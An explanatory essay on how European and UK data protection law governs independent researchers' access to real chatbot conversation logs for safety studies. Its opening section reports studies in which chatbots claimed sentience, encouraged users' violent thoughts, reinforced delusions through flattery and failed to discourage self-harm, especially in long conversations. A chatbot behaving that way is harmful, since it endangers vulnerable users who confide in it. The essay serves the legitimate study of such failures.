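# Legal routes for independent researchers to study real chatbot conversations for safety

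## What chatbot conversations contain, who holds them and which laws apply

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI. About a tenth of the world's population was using it by July 2025, according to an OpenAI study cited in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 paper's own sample of 300 users, the most common topics were health and finance.

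Every exchange with a chatbot leaves a conversation log, which records the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and details such as the time and the model. Most logs are stored on the servers of the company that runs the chatbot. Independent researchers, who neither work for that company nor answer to it, need another way to get access to the logs. In Europe, the law largely determines which routes they can use and on what conditions.

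### Why safety research needs real conversations

Researchers can learn a good deal about a chatbot without conversation logs by sending it test prompts and grading the answers. This works well for checking whether a model refuses a particular dangerous request. Two linked studies led by Jared Moore of Stanford University show why it works badly for harm that builds up over weeks.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by chatbot use, according to them or their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the team used a language model to label them and checked 560 of the labels by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Declarations of romantic interest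 were much more common in long conversations. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

The follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users in those logs, replayed them to other models, and had each model write the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. That rose to 41.1% when the same stretch came after 350 earlier messages. A tester who wrote only short prompts would have found the lower rate. Replaying logs can't show how a user would have reacted to a better answer, because the user's next message responds to what the old model wrote. For that, researchers need logs of people talking to the newer model.

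Moore's team recruited people who had already come to harm, so these logs can't show how often chatbots reinforce false beliefs. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences, has documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). To calculate a rate, researchers would also need a broad sample of ordinary use that shows how many people had similar conversations without being harmed.

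Misuse is even harder to study. Testers who write prompts about fraud or hacking have to imagine what a criminal would type. With logs, researchers could see what people actually ask for, whether they split a task into harmless-looking pieces, and what they try after a refusal. But people who misuse chatbots are presumably the least likely to volunteer their histories, so researchers probably need records that they can get without relying on users to share them.

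### What a log contains

Karnam and colleagues describe the files that ChatGPT users get when they download their own data. The main file holds the conversations, with an identifier, creation time, content type and model name for each message and reply. Other files list the conversations the user has shared with other people, the replies the user has rated, and the PDFs and images that the user uploaded or ChatGPT generated. A profile file contains the user's name, phone number and email address, and the researchers chose not to collect it.

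Even routine metadata is useful to safety researchers. Timestamps can help them identify a user who writes through the night or returns to one topic every day for a month. The model name lets them compare conversations before and after a new release.

ChatGPT also keeps notes about the user, called memory, which it draws on in later conversations. These notes appear inside the conversation file as entries by an internal tool called "bio", so leaving out the profile file does not remove them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 2,050 such entries in the data of 80 users, who had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. Automated labelling classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data of the kinds that EU law treats as especially sensitive, most often health data. More than half of the users had at least one sensitive entry.

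A chatbot conversation can record a lot in a single night. In an invented example, Marta, who lives in Lyon, writes to a chatbot about her brother Paul.

| Field | What the log holds | Whom it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Marta writes that Paul lost his job at a bakery, which she names, and has stopped taking his lithium. She adds that she hasn't slept for three days. | Marta, Paul |
| Reply | The chatbot suggests ways to raise the subject with Paul and gives the number of a crisis line. | Marta, Paul |
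| Time | 14 October, 02:14 | Marta |
| Model | The name of the model that wrote the reply | Nobody |
| Memory | A note that the user's brother has bipolar disorder and that she looks after him | Marta, Paul |
| Uploaded file | A photo of Paul's discharge letter from hospital, with his psychiatrist's signature | Paul, the psychiatrist |

Neither Paul nor the psychiatrist has ever used the chatbot, yet the most sensitive facts in the log are about Paul. Deleting Marta's name would do little to protect him, because a neighbour who knows the bakery could still identify him. In its consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, advises researchers to consider the effects on family members and friends for this sort of reason.

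The identifying details are often the ones a safety researcher needs. No one can judge whether the reply to Marta was good without knowing that Paul had come off lithium. *DelusionEval* released stretches of up to 20 messages after eight people had checked them for leftover identifiers. It withheld the longer versions, the ones that revealed the effect of long conversations, because it could not reliably remove identifiers from them.

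### Who holds the logs

The company that runs a chatbot (the provider) holds the most conversations, in principle all those stored for every user. Users can also obtain copies of their own conversations. If a user creates a shared link to a conversation, anyone with the link can read it. Some websites offer free access to a chatbot by passing visitors' messages to a provider's model, and these websites have their own record of the conversations. WildChat, a large research dataset, came from such a site. Other people and groups sometimes have logs too. Moore's team received some from relatives and some through the Human Line Project.

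The routes open to a researcher follow from that list:

- ask users to donate their own histories
- collect conversations that users have made public through shared links
- download a dataset that a free-access site or another research team has released
- go to the provider, either with its cooperation or with the help of a regulator or a court

These routes lead to different material. Visitors to the WildChat site knew in advance that it would share their conversations, which averaged 1.7 turns (a message and its reply) by Karnam and colleagues' calculation. The average among the 300 donors in Karnam and colleagues' own study was 6.0. Donated histories would therefore be better for studying a crisis that unfolds over weeks. A researcher who wants to know how common such crises are among all users will eventually need the provider, because no other holder has every user's conversations.

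### The terms of European data protection law

Whichever route researchers take, they usually end up with a lot of information about people. The main EU law governing such information is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The United Kingdom has kept its own version since leaving the EU.

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified indirectly, through a location or a combination of facts, so Marta's log is personal data about Paul as well as her.

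The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. OpenAI is a controller for what it does with its users' logs. Once a university obtains some of those logs for its own study, it becomes the controller for that study. The EDPB draft treats the institution, not the individual scientist, as the controller in most cases. A fully independent researcher with no affiliation to any research organisation may be the exception, and would then carry the legal duties personally. A body that sets the purpose and essential methods of a study can be a controller without ever seeing the data, so an institution doesn't stop being one just by handing the files to someone else.

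Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The EDPB draft discusses three of them for research: the consent of the people concerned, a task in the public interest laid down in EU or national law, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest requires a real interest, a need for the data, and a balancing of that interest against the rights of the people whose data is used. The GDPR's special rules for scientific research relax some duties and add safeguards, but they don't remove the need for a legal basis.

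Special-category data are data on health, sex life, political opinion, religion and similar matters. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids their use unless an exception applies, and the researcher needs that exception in addition to a legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reads the category to include data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, so the word "lithium" may be enough even if the user never names a diagnosis. A researcher with a large set of chatbot logs should therefore assume that it contains special-category data.

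Data are pseudonymised when a code has replaced the direct identifiers but someone with additional information could still link the code to the person. If a researcher stores Marta's history as "participant 41" and the university keeps the key in a safe, the history is pseudonymised and the GDPR still applies in full for that university. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody can identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Researchers often write "anonymised" when they have only removed names. The EDPB draft warns against giving participants the impression that such data are anonymous.

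Some of these rules may change under a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026) announced that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on the amendments. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council was then about to negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions.

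### When the GDPR reaches researchers outside the EU

Under Article 3 of the GDPR, if an organisation runs a study as part of the work of its establishment in the EU, the regulation covers all participants, including those who live elsewhere. About half of the 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* lived in the United States, but the GDPR very likely protects them too, because several of the authors work at German and Dutch institutions.

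The GDPR can apply to a researcher with no base in the EU when the data concern people who are there. The law firm Harneys quotes the two triggers: offering goods or services to those people, or monitoring their behaviour within the Union. A Californian team that recruits French users and analyses a year of their conversations is fairly clearly monitoring behaviour. A team that downloads an old dataset and counts refusals, without following any individual, has a better argument that it is not monitoring behaviour.

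The GDPR's territorial scope test applies to each use of data rather than to the organisation as a whole, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* explains. An American university can therefore be subject to the GDPR for one project but not another. One employee who happens to be in the EU is not enough to bring a project under the GDPR.

### Obtaining data, using them and ethics approval

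The GDPR gives individuals a right to see their own data but gives researchers no general right to see anyone else's. Researcher access falls under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines and puts the heaviest duties on the largest ones. Under Article 40(4), researchers approved by a national regulator can request non-public data from the largest services to study large-scale risks, such as harm to minors or to public health. The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA on 31 August 2026.

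A right to obtain data is separate from permission to use them. If a regulator orders a company to give logs to a university, the university still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and, for the sensitive parts, an exception under Article 9. The same applies to a public dataset. Its licence lets anyone download the file, but the publishers can't waive the rights of the people whose conversations are in it. Being able to open a shared link also doesn't determine what a researcher may do with the contents.

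An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) judges whether a study treats its participants decently. It can't grant access to a company's servers, and its approval is not one of the six grounds in Article 6.

Consent causes the most trouble because it means different things in research ethics and in the GDPR. Ethics rules often require people to agree to take part in a study. According to the EDPB draft, that agreement does not always meet the conditions for consent as a legal basis under the GDPR, especially where the GDPR requires explicit consent for special-category data. Researchers may put both requests on one form if participants can clearly tell them apart. They may need a separate form for complex or sensitive projects, which would seem to include a study of people's conversations about their mental health.

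The three permissions are fairly easy to see in donation studies. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, donors obtained their data through their own right of access and gave explicit informed consent to share it, and the ethics board at the researchers' institution approved the study. But donors can consent only for themselves. If Marta donated her history, her consent would cover only the information about her. Paul would not have consented, so the researchers would need a different legal basis, and a different exception for his health data, before they could use what she wrote about him.

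## The GDPR's special rules for scientific research

The GDPR applies to scientific research, although people often talk about its "research exemption". Several articles each relax one particular duty for scientific research, and a study can benefit from one relaxation without qualifying for the others. None of these articles gives researchers a right to obtain data, so a university can't use them to make OpenAI hand over conversation logs. They do determine much of what the university may do with logs that it gets some other way.

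The most detailed guide to these rules is the EDPB draft of 15 April 2026. Public consultation on it ran until 25 June, according to *Guidelines on data processing for scientific research*, a notice on the Icelandic government's portal, island.is. The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version. The draft isn't binding, but it comes from the authorities that enforce the GDPR, so researchers should have a good reason to depart from it.

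### Reusing conversations for research

Article 5(1)(b) requires a controller to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them later for incompatible ones. Someone who writes to a chatbot wants an answer, and studying how chatbots handle crises is a different purpose. For most new purposes, the controller must do a compatibility test, which considers factors such as the link between the two purposes and the consequences for the people concerned. The controller can skip this test for scientific research because the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose.

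A controller still has to check that the new use is lawful. According to the EDPB, it can often keep its original legal basis if that was public interest or legitimate interest. Consent is harder to carry over. Suppose a team collects donated histories, with consent, for a study of flattery by chatbots, and later wants to use them to study political persuasion. The presumption of compatibility covers the change of purpose, but unless the donors originally consented to a wider area of research, the team would have to ask them again or find another legal basis. It would also have to check that its exception for special-category data fits the new study.

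The presumption doesn't cover reusing research data for other purposes. If the same team wanted to sell the histories to a company for a non-research purpose, it would have to do the compatibility test.

### Passing logs from one controller to another

When a provider agrees to give a university a sample of logs that it didn't collect for research, the EDPB treats the handover as further use for research, and neither the provider nor the university has to do a compatibility test. The same is true when EU or national law obliges the provider to supply the data, as the DSA sometimes does.

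Each of them needs its own legal basis, though, and its own exception for any special-category data. National law may add conditions for health data. A provider that doesn't want to share therefore has a weak argument if it objects that its users gave their data for a different purpose. It has a better argument if it lacks an Article 9 exception for disclosing what users wrote about their health.

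### Keeping the data

Controllers normally have to delete personal data, or make them anonymous, once they no longer need them for the original purpose. Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage if the data will serve only research, certain kinds of archiving or statistics. Under the EDPB draft, researchers can usually keep data after a project ends for as long as others may need them to check the results. They can also keep data for future projects if they name a more specific area than "future scientific research" and can explain roughly how they'll use the data. They must set the storage period, or at least the criteria for it, before they start, and periodically review whether they still need everything.

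Safety researchers have a good reason to want long storage, because they can replay old conversations to newly released models, as *DelusionEval* did with other models. A team that expects to do this should put it in the research plan, tell participants, and decide which parts of the logs the later tests would need. In the invented case of Marta, who wrote to a chatbot about her brother Paul's illness, the team might keep the text and timestamps but delete the photo of Paul's discharge letter.

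### Telling people that they are in a study

When a controller gets personal data directly from someone, it must tell that person what it will do with the data. Article 14 imposes a similar duty when the data come from somewhere else. In a donation study, Marta would get this information along with her consent form. Paul never dealt with the researchers, so Article 14 would apply to him.

Under Article 14(5)(b), researchers do not have to inform people individually if doing so is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB wants researchers to read these exceptions narrowly and not use them routinely. The signs of disproportionate effort it lists include a very large number of people, contact details that are out of date or hard to find, and data more than ten years old. No ChatGPT log will be that old before late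 2032, so chatbot researchers will have to rely on the other signs.

The case for not informing Paul seems fairly strong. The researchers know his first name and the bakery where he used to work. To inform him, they would first have to identify him, which their safeguards are supposed to prevent. A letter would also tell him what his sister had written about him.

The third ground covers covert research, in which people would behave differently if they knew about the study. The EDPB accepts this only where it is strictly necessary. The argument is weak for old logs, because a notice sent now can't change what people have already typed. The notice could still distort the sample if the people with the most troubling conversations were the most likely to object.

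Researchers who rely on an exception should still give public notice, for instance on a web page or through an organisation that represents the people concerned. A provider that supplied the logs probably has the users' email addresses and could send the notice for the university. The EDPB recommends this sort of cooperation and gives the example of health centres that tell their patients about a university's study.

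Labels that researchers attach to people are also personal data. The EDPB gives the example of a researcher who diagnoses a psychological condition from information a participant provided. The diagnosis counts as new data that did not come directly from the participant, so Article 14 applies to it. A team that marks a donor's messages as delusional or suicidal, as Moore's team did, should therefore mention the labelling in the information it gives donors.

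### Erasure and objection

People can ask a controller to erase their data in several situations, such as after they withdraw consent. Article 17(3)(d) lets researchers refuse if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one of 300 donors' histories before the analysis starts would hardly meet that test. A team with 19 participants might have a better case for refusing, especially after publication, when other scientists want to check the results.

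A researcher who relies on consent shouldn't count on this exception. The EDPB explains that withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, but the researcher must then stop using them. If no other legal basis justifies keeping the data, the researcher must also delete or anonymize them.

The right to object matters most when researchers rely on something other than consent. Under Article 21(6), people can object to the use of their data in research for reasons related to their own situation, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends this exception to cases where a controller's legitimate interest coincides with a public interest, so public universities aren't the only ones that can rely on it. Researchers will often have no reason to use the exception. For example, if Paul's psychiatrist objected to having his signature in a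 dataset, the team could remove the letter.

These rights also vary between countries. Article 89(2) allows EU or national law to restrict the rights of access, correction and objection for research that they would seriously hinder. A team with partners in three countries may therefore have to check three sets of rules. The EDPB draft doesn't cover the national rules.

### The safeguards

All these relaxations depend on the safeguards in Article 89(1), which mainly require researchers to use no more personal data than they need. Researchers should use anonymous data if those are enough to answer the question, and pseudonymised data otherwise. The EDPB accepts directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. Safety researchers will mostly work with pseudonymised logs and will need other protections too. The EDPB's suggestions include ethical oversight, confidentiality agreements, and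 secure systems in which researchers can analyse data but not copy them.

One of its examples could serve as a model for giving researchers access to chatbot logs. A public education agency holds school records that include teachers' diaries about pupils' behaviour and well-being. Like chat logs, these diaries contain free text about a person's problems. Researchers apply with a detailed plan, and need ethical approval if they want health data. They work on pseudonymised records remotely and can download aggregate results, but no personal data.

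### What counts as scientific research

The GDPR has no definition of scientific research. Its preamble asks for a broad reading that includes applied and privately funded work. The EDPB accepts this but limits the special rules to work that is genuinely scientific, and expects the controller to be able to prove it. The draft lists six factors:

1. **Method.** The researchers work systematically, in the way their field expects, for example with a research plan. Exploratory work can have an objective in place of a hypothesis.
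2. **Ethics.** They follow the ethical standards of their field.
3. **Verifiability.** They aim for results that others can check and criticise, normally after peer review, and they share those results.
4. **Independence.** They are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish what they find. They have suitable qualifications or work under someone who does.
5. **Aim.** They want to add to society's general knowledge and well-being, though they may also have a commercial aim.
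6. **Contribution.** The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

If a project meets all six factors, the controller can presume that it is scientific research. If it doesn't, the controller has to justify calling it research, which gets easier the more factors are present. Preparatory work, such as filtering or pseudonymising logs, can also count as research. So can running an archive of conversations for future studies, if the archive has suitable rules about who may use it and for what.

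A university team that studies donated conversations should normally meet all six, because it has qualified staff and an ethics committee and intends to publish. The most likely problem is independence, particularly if the logs come from the company under study. The EDPB accepts limits on publication that protect trade secrets. But a contract that let the company block an unwelcome finding would be a problem, because the team would no longer be free to publish its results.

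The engineers at a small non-profit safety group may not have PhDs, but the EDPB mentions a PhD only as an example of a qualification and also accepts proven experience or recognition in the field. A record of published chatbot evaluations should be enough. Meeting the ethics requirement is harder, because a small group rarely has its own ethics committee. One of the EDPB's examples suggests that working with a university could solve this. In the example, a start-up that wants to study bias in generative AI teams up with a university faculty, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The project qualifies even though the company may use the results commercially.

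If the group also campaigns against the companies it studies, it should disclose this, because under the draft, researchers should be open about values that may influence their work. Campaigning doesn't disqualify the group, but a study that collected only the worst conversations and presented them as typical would have trouble meeting the first factor. The group may also want to withhold prompts that make a chatbot give dangerous answers. The draft allows legitimate limits on sharing but doesn't discuss this case. Withholding a few prompts would probably be acceptable if others could still check the method.

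A lone auditor can meet most of the factors if she has a solid track record, writes a plan and publishes her methods and results. But she may have neither ethical review nor peer review, so she probably couldn't rely on the presumption and would have to write down why her project still counts as research. A university supervisor or an outside ethics committee would help a lot. If a company hired her and kept the report to itself, her work would look more like the EDPB's counterexample, a retailer whose marketing staff analyse customer data for the company's own use.

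A journalist would usually find it harder to qualify for the GDPR's research rules. Even a reporter who systematically checks 500 shared conversations for bad medical advice is normally writing for the public, without peer review or a scientific question. The GDPR has a separate rule for journalism.

### Journalism

Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression. Where necessary, they must create exemptions, which can cover most of the regulation, including its basic principles and people's rights over their data. Journalists don't have to meet the six factors, and these exemptions can give them more freedom than scientists have, though how much more depends on the country.

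The auditor might be able to use this rule too. *Buivids* (2019) concerned a man who had filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube. The EU's Court of Justice held that someone who is not a professional journalist can qualify if their sole aim is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. That could cover a published investigation of a chatbot, but it fits less well if she mainly wants to build a dataset for others to use.

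### The British definition

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a definition of scientific research to the UK GDPR. It covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, and whether or not it is commercial. This test looks easier to meet than the EDPB's, especially for people outside institutions. A British auditor with a sound method wouldn't have to explain the lack of peer review in the same way, though she would still need safeguards and a legal basis.

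### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon have a statutory definition of scientific research as well. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the definition that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. It covers research that can also support innovation, including "technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to benefit society's knowledge and well-being, and follow ethical standards. It may also serve a commercial interest.

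The Commission's text includes three of the EDPB's six factors, in almost the same words, but leaves out systematic method, verifiability and independence. These omissions would help a lone auditor, but they would help AI companies more. A company could more easily describe internal work on its users' conversations as research, even if it published nothing, and then claim the longer storage period.

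The Commission also wants to exempt researchers from informing people individually in some cases where they collected the data directly from those people. The research exceptions in Article 14 don't currently cover those cases.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Omnibus. White reports that they objected most strongly to a narrower definition of personal data. On research, the EDPB draft cites the opinion for the point that a compatible purpose doesn't by itself make a use of data lawful.

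Digital-rights groups had a more basic objection. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's text as an attempt to expand the definition of research. They and some members of the European Parliament worry that a wider definition would mean lighter duties for more organisations and so less protection for everyone else. Wyber, who writes from the perspective of universities and libraries, considers the concern legitimate but thinks deleting the definition would leave researchers with the uncertainty they already have. I think he's right about the uncertainty, but a definition that doesn't require research to be verifiable or independent would resolve it mostly in the companies' favour.

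The Council of the EU first moved towards the critics' position with a compromise text that appeared to drop the definition altogether, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The definition seems to have returned by 21 October 2026, when the member states agreed their negotiating position. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, praises the progress in that position but asks for a definition that is based on research methods, whatever the expected use, and that includes exploratory work and attempts to reproduce earlier results. Including reproduction matters for chatbot safety because an outside team that checks a company's claims about its own users may find nothing new.

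Parliament has not settled its position. Its two lead committees published a joint draft report in late June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That report largely kept the Commission's definition, but according to Wyber, the two members in charge have since proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand's removes the sentence about commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. Most independent safety researchers could work under Kaljurand's version, but company teams might not qualify.

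Some of the other amendments, from members on the far left and the far right, would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI from scientific research. This presumably wouldn't affect a team that only read and counted conversations, but a team that trained a model on them to detect users in crisis might be unable to rely on the research rules for that part of its work. Other members want the law to confirm that building and testing AI can be research.

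Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and can negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. A team planning a study now should therefore work with the current GDPR and document how it meets the EDPB's six factors.

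## Legitimate interest as a legal basis, and the extra rule for sensitive data

Researchers who get conversations from a company or website have usually had no contact with the people who wrote them, so they can't easily ask for consent. The two realistic legal bases left under the GDPR are legitimate interest (Article 6(1)(f)) and a public-interest task laid down in law (Article 6(1)(e)). The choice depends mostly on what kind of organisation the researchers work for.

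### Why public universities usually need a different basis

Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks, because lawmakers are supposed to decide what data authorities may use. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft on legitimate interest, allow exceptions only for activities outside those tasks. Research is one of a public university's main tasks, so where national law treats the university as a public authority, its researchers need to rely on Article 6(1)(e) instead.

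According to the EDPB draft on research, the law behind a public-interest task can authorise a body to do research in a certain field without describing the specific study. The draft's examples include the French Research Code, Finland's Data Protection Act and Sweden's law on higher education. Dutch law also makes research a public task. The UNL Data Protection Officers, who work for the Dutch universities, have asked the EDPB to confirm that Article 6(1)(e) can be the main basis for universities with such a task. They treat a participant's agreement to take part as a matter of research ethics, separate from the legal basis.

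A private body can also use Article 6(1)(e) if a law covers its activities. Doing useful work for the public isn't enough without such a law, and a small non-profit will rarely find one. Most non-profits and companies will therefore look to legitimate interest. If a university and a non-profit run a study together as joint controllers, each can rely on its own legal basis.

### The three steps

A controller should go through all three steps of the legitimate-interest test before it starts using the data, and keep a written record.

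**Interest.** The interest must be lawful, precise and real. In examples from the EDPB, a neighbourhood-watch group's wish to install cameras "for the greater good of society" is too vague to assess, and a newspaper that stores former subscribers' details in case it launches a new magazine has only a hypothetical interest.

Using the data must be **necessary**, not just useful. If the controller could reach its goal just as effectively in a less intrusive way, it must do that instead.

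In the **balancing test**, the controller checks that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't override its own interests. It considers how private the data are, how many people the study affects, what could go wrong for them and what they could reasonably expect. Some impact is acceptable if it is proportionate. If the controller fails the test, it can add safeguards and repeat it.

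The EDPB draft on research makes balancing easier for scientists. They can often give their work significant weight, even when it is commercial, because genuine research benefits society. They still have to consider what the people whose data they use expect, which they can learn by consulting organisations that represent those people. Safeguards improve the balance only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so a mandatory data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people) does not count.

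The Digital Omnibus may put part of this into the GDPR. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported clarifying that research can rely on legitimate interest if it meets all the conditions, according to Stevens & Bolton's *European data protection bodies adopt a joint opinion* (2026). The two bodies added that another legal basis is sometimes more suitable.

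### A study of 100,000 conversations

Suppose a non-profit in Berlin wants to measure how a chatbot answers adults who mention self-harm. A company that runs a free chatbot site offers the non-profit 100,000 stored conversations. Assume the project meets the EDPB's six factors for scientific research.

The non-profit could state its interest as finding out how often this chatbot discourages self-harm and gives details of a crisis service, and publishing the answer. "Making AI safer" would be too vague. It should describe this as its own research interest, because the EDPB distinguishes the interests of a controller or a specific third party from those of society in general. It also needs a study that it is ready to carry out, because collecting the logs now in case someone thinks of a question later would repeat the newspaper's mistake.

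To show necessity, the non-profit first has to explain why it can't use test prompts. It can cite *DelusionEval*, in which models failed more often late in long conversations.

The non-profit then has to justify the number of conversations. If one conversation in 200 mentions self-harm and the chatbot handles 30% of those badly, a set of 100,000 would contain about 500 relevant conversations, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 4 percentage points. A set of 10,000 would contain about 50, and the margin would be about 13 points. The non-profit can therefore defend searching a large set, but it doesn't need to read all of it. The company could run a filter on its own servers and hand over only the matches and a random sample of the rest, so that the non-profit can check what the filter missed. The search still uses personal data, so the assessment has to cover it.

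Balancing is the hardest part. The matches would contain some of the most private things people write, and many of the writers would be vulnerable. A relative or employer who recognised someone could do them lasting harm. But the study could show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to people in this situation.

Keeping the files secure and removing unnecessary details wouldn't tip the balance, because the GDPR requires both anyway. The non-profit could offer more than that:

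- a notice from the company to its users before the handover, with a right to opt out without giving a reason
- deletion on request, even where the GDPR would let the researchers refuse
- an oversight board that includes people who have lived through a similar crisis
- a contract with penalties for anyone who tries to identify a user

With these measures the study would probably pass, though the outcome depends heavily on how the non-profit gets and uses the text.

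| Plan | What changes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit gets only the few messages around each mention of self-harm | It learns little else about the user, but can't tell whether answers get worse in long conversations | Passes most easily |
| It reads the matches in full, in a secure environment that doesn't allow copying | It learns much more about users and their families, which it can justify if it is studying long conversations | Probably passes |
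| It copies all 100,000 conversations to its own computers | It has no use for most of them | Fails on necessity |
| It publishes the matches in full for anyone to download | It can't stop strangers from identifying users, or recover the copies if someone objects | Very probably fails on balancing |

Other scientists need to check the non-profit's results, and it might defend the open download on that ground, but it could let them into the secure environment instead.

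The non-profit should also decide in advance what to do if a recent conversation suggests that someone is in immediate danger. It couldn't identify the user, but the company might be able to contact them.

#### If some of the users are minors

Article 6(1)(f) singles out children for protection. According to the EDPB's 2024 guidelines, a child's interests should generally prevail if they conflict with the controller's, but a controller can rely on legitimate interest where the two coincide. The non-profit could reasonably argue that they coincide in a study of how chatbots answer suicidal teenagers. The EDPB says that the child's best interests may concern an individual child or children in general, so the non-profit could point to the benefit for teenagers who use the chatbot later. But the child whose messages the researchers read would bear the risk and might not benefit from the study.

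The claim would be much weaker for a study of flattery in business advice, which should leave out minors' accounts. The Berlin non-profit set out to study adults, but a free site may not know its users' ages. The non-profit would therefore have to look for signs that a user is a minor, such as references to school, and delete those conversations. If it wanted to include teenagers, it should plan a separate assessment with short extracts and stricter access.

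### What people who confide in a chatbot expect

The strongest argument against the Berlin study is that people who tell a chatbot about self-harm don't expect strangers to study what they wrote. A sentence in a privacy policy wouldn't change that, because the EDPB says that neither informing people nor common practice in an industry is in itself enough to make a use of their data reasonably expected. The EDPB relies partly on a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without consent.

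The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft on the automated collection of web pages to train AI, further supports the argument. Public comments were due by 30 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. The draft accepts that people who post publicly are more likely to expect others to use their posts, but says they can't always expect it. Most chatbot users haven't posted anything publicly. The draft also warns that large-scale collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves. A safety study would harm the people it is meant to protect if they stopped asking for help because researchers might read their conversations.

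Those who think legitimate interest is enough can reply that expectations are only one factor in the balance. If researchers could use only volunteers' conversations, they'd learn little about everyone else, and the company would remain the only one able to check how its product treats people in crisis. Some commenters on the EDPB draft on research raised a similar general concern. One *Public consultation response* accepts the need for robust protection but argues that the rules should enable research in the public interest without "obstructing or unduly stifling" it.

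The critics seem right about open datasets, and about any study that users would first learn about from the news. Their argument is weaker against a study that uses short extracts in a secure environment after a clear notice. An opt-out removes much of the surprise, though researchers may lose some of the conversations they most need. A non-profit that can't persuade the company to send a notice would have a considerably weaker case.

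### Why passing the test is not enough

Conversations about self-harm contain health data, and others reveal a user's sex life, religion or politics. The controller needs an exception under Article 9 to process this data, even if it passes the legitimate-interest test under Article 6.

Sensitive facts that someone could infer from the text count too. According to the EDPB, which follows the Court of Justice, it doesn't matter whether the researchers are looking for such facts or whether the inferences are correct. If a user asks how to take her medication while fasting for Ramadan, the question points to both her health and her religion. If a filter mistakes a novelist's question about suicide for a personal crisis, the label is still sensitive data about the novelist. When a controller collects a set of data as a block and can't separate out the sensitive items at collection, a single sensitive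 item makes the whole set sensitive. A set of 100,000 chatbot conversations will almost certainly contain at least one.

The draft on scraping gives some leeway to AI developers who collect sensitive data by accident. The EDPB bases this on *GC and Others* (2019), a Court of Justice ruling about search engines. The developer's activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways, and the developer must not be seeking sensitive data, must filter them out beforehand, and must delete any it finds later. A study that searches for mentions of self-harm is seeking sensitive data, so it needs one of the ordinary exceptions.

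### Explicit consent or a national research law

Explicit consent is the simplest exception when researchers can reach the users, as they can in donation studies, but the Berlin non-profit has no way to reach them. The company could ask its users on the non-profit's behalf, but those who agreed would probably differ from those who didn't, especially in a study of self-harm.

The other main option is Article 9(2)(j), which lets EU or national law permit research on sensitive data without consent. The law must be proportionate and provide specific safeguards. The EDPB lists provisions from several countries in its draft, including Germany, Denmark and France, but says it hasn't reviewed them. Researchers have to establish for themselves that a law covers their project and that they follow its safeguards.

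Germany has such an exception in section 27 of its *Federal Data Protection Act* (2017). According to the English text in DSGVO-Portal's *Data processing for purposes of scientific or historical research*, the data must be necessary for the research, and the controller's interests must "substantially outweigh" those of the person concerned. This is stricter than the balancing test in Article 6(1)(f), which a controller can pass as long as the other person's interests don't override its own. A study that only just passes that test would fail under section 27. This gives the Berlin non-profit a strong reason to use short extracts and a secure environment, even if it could defend something more intrusive under Article 6.

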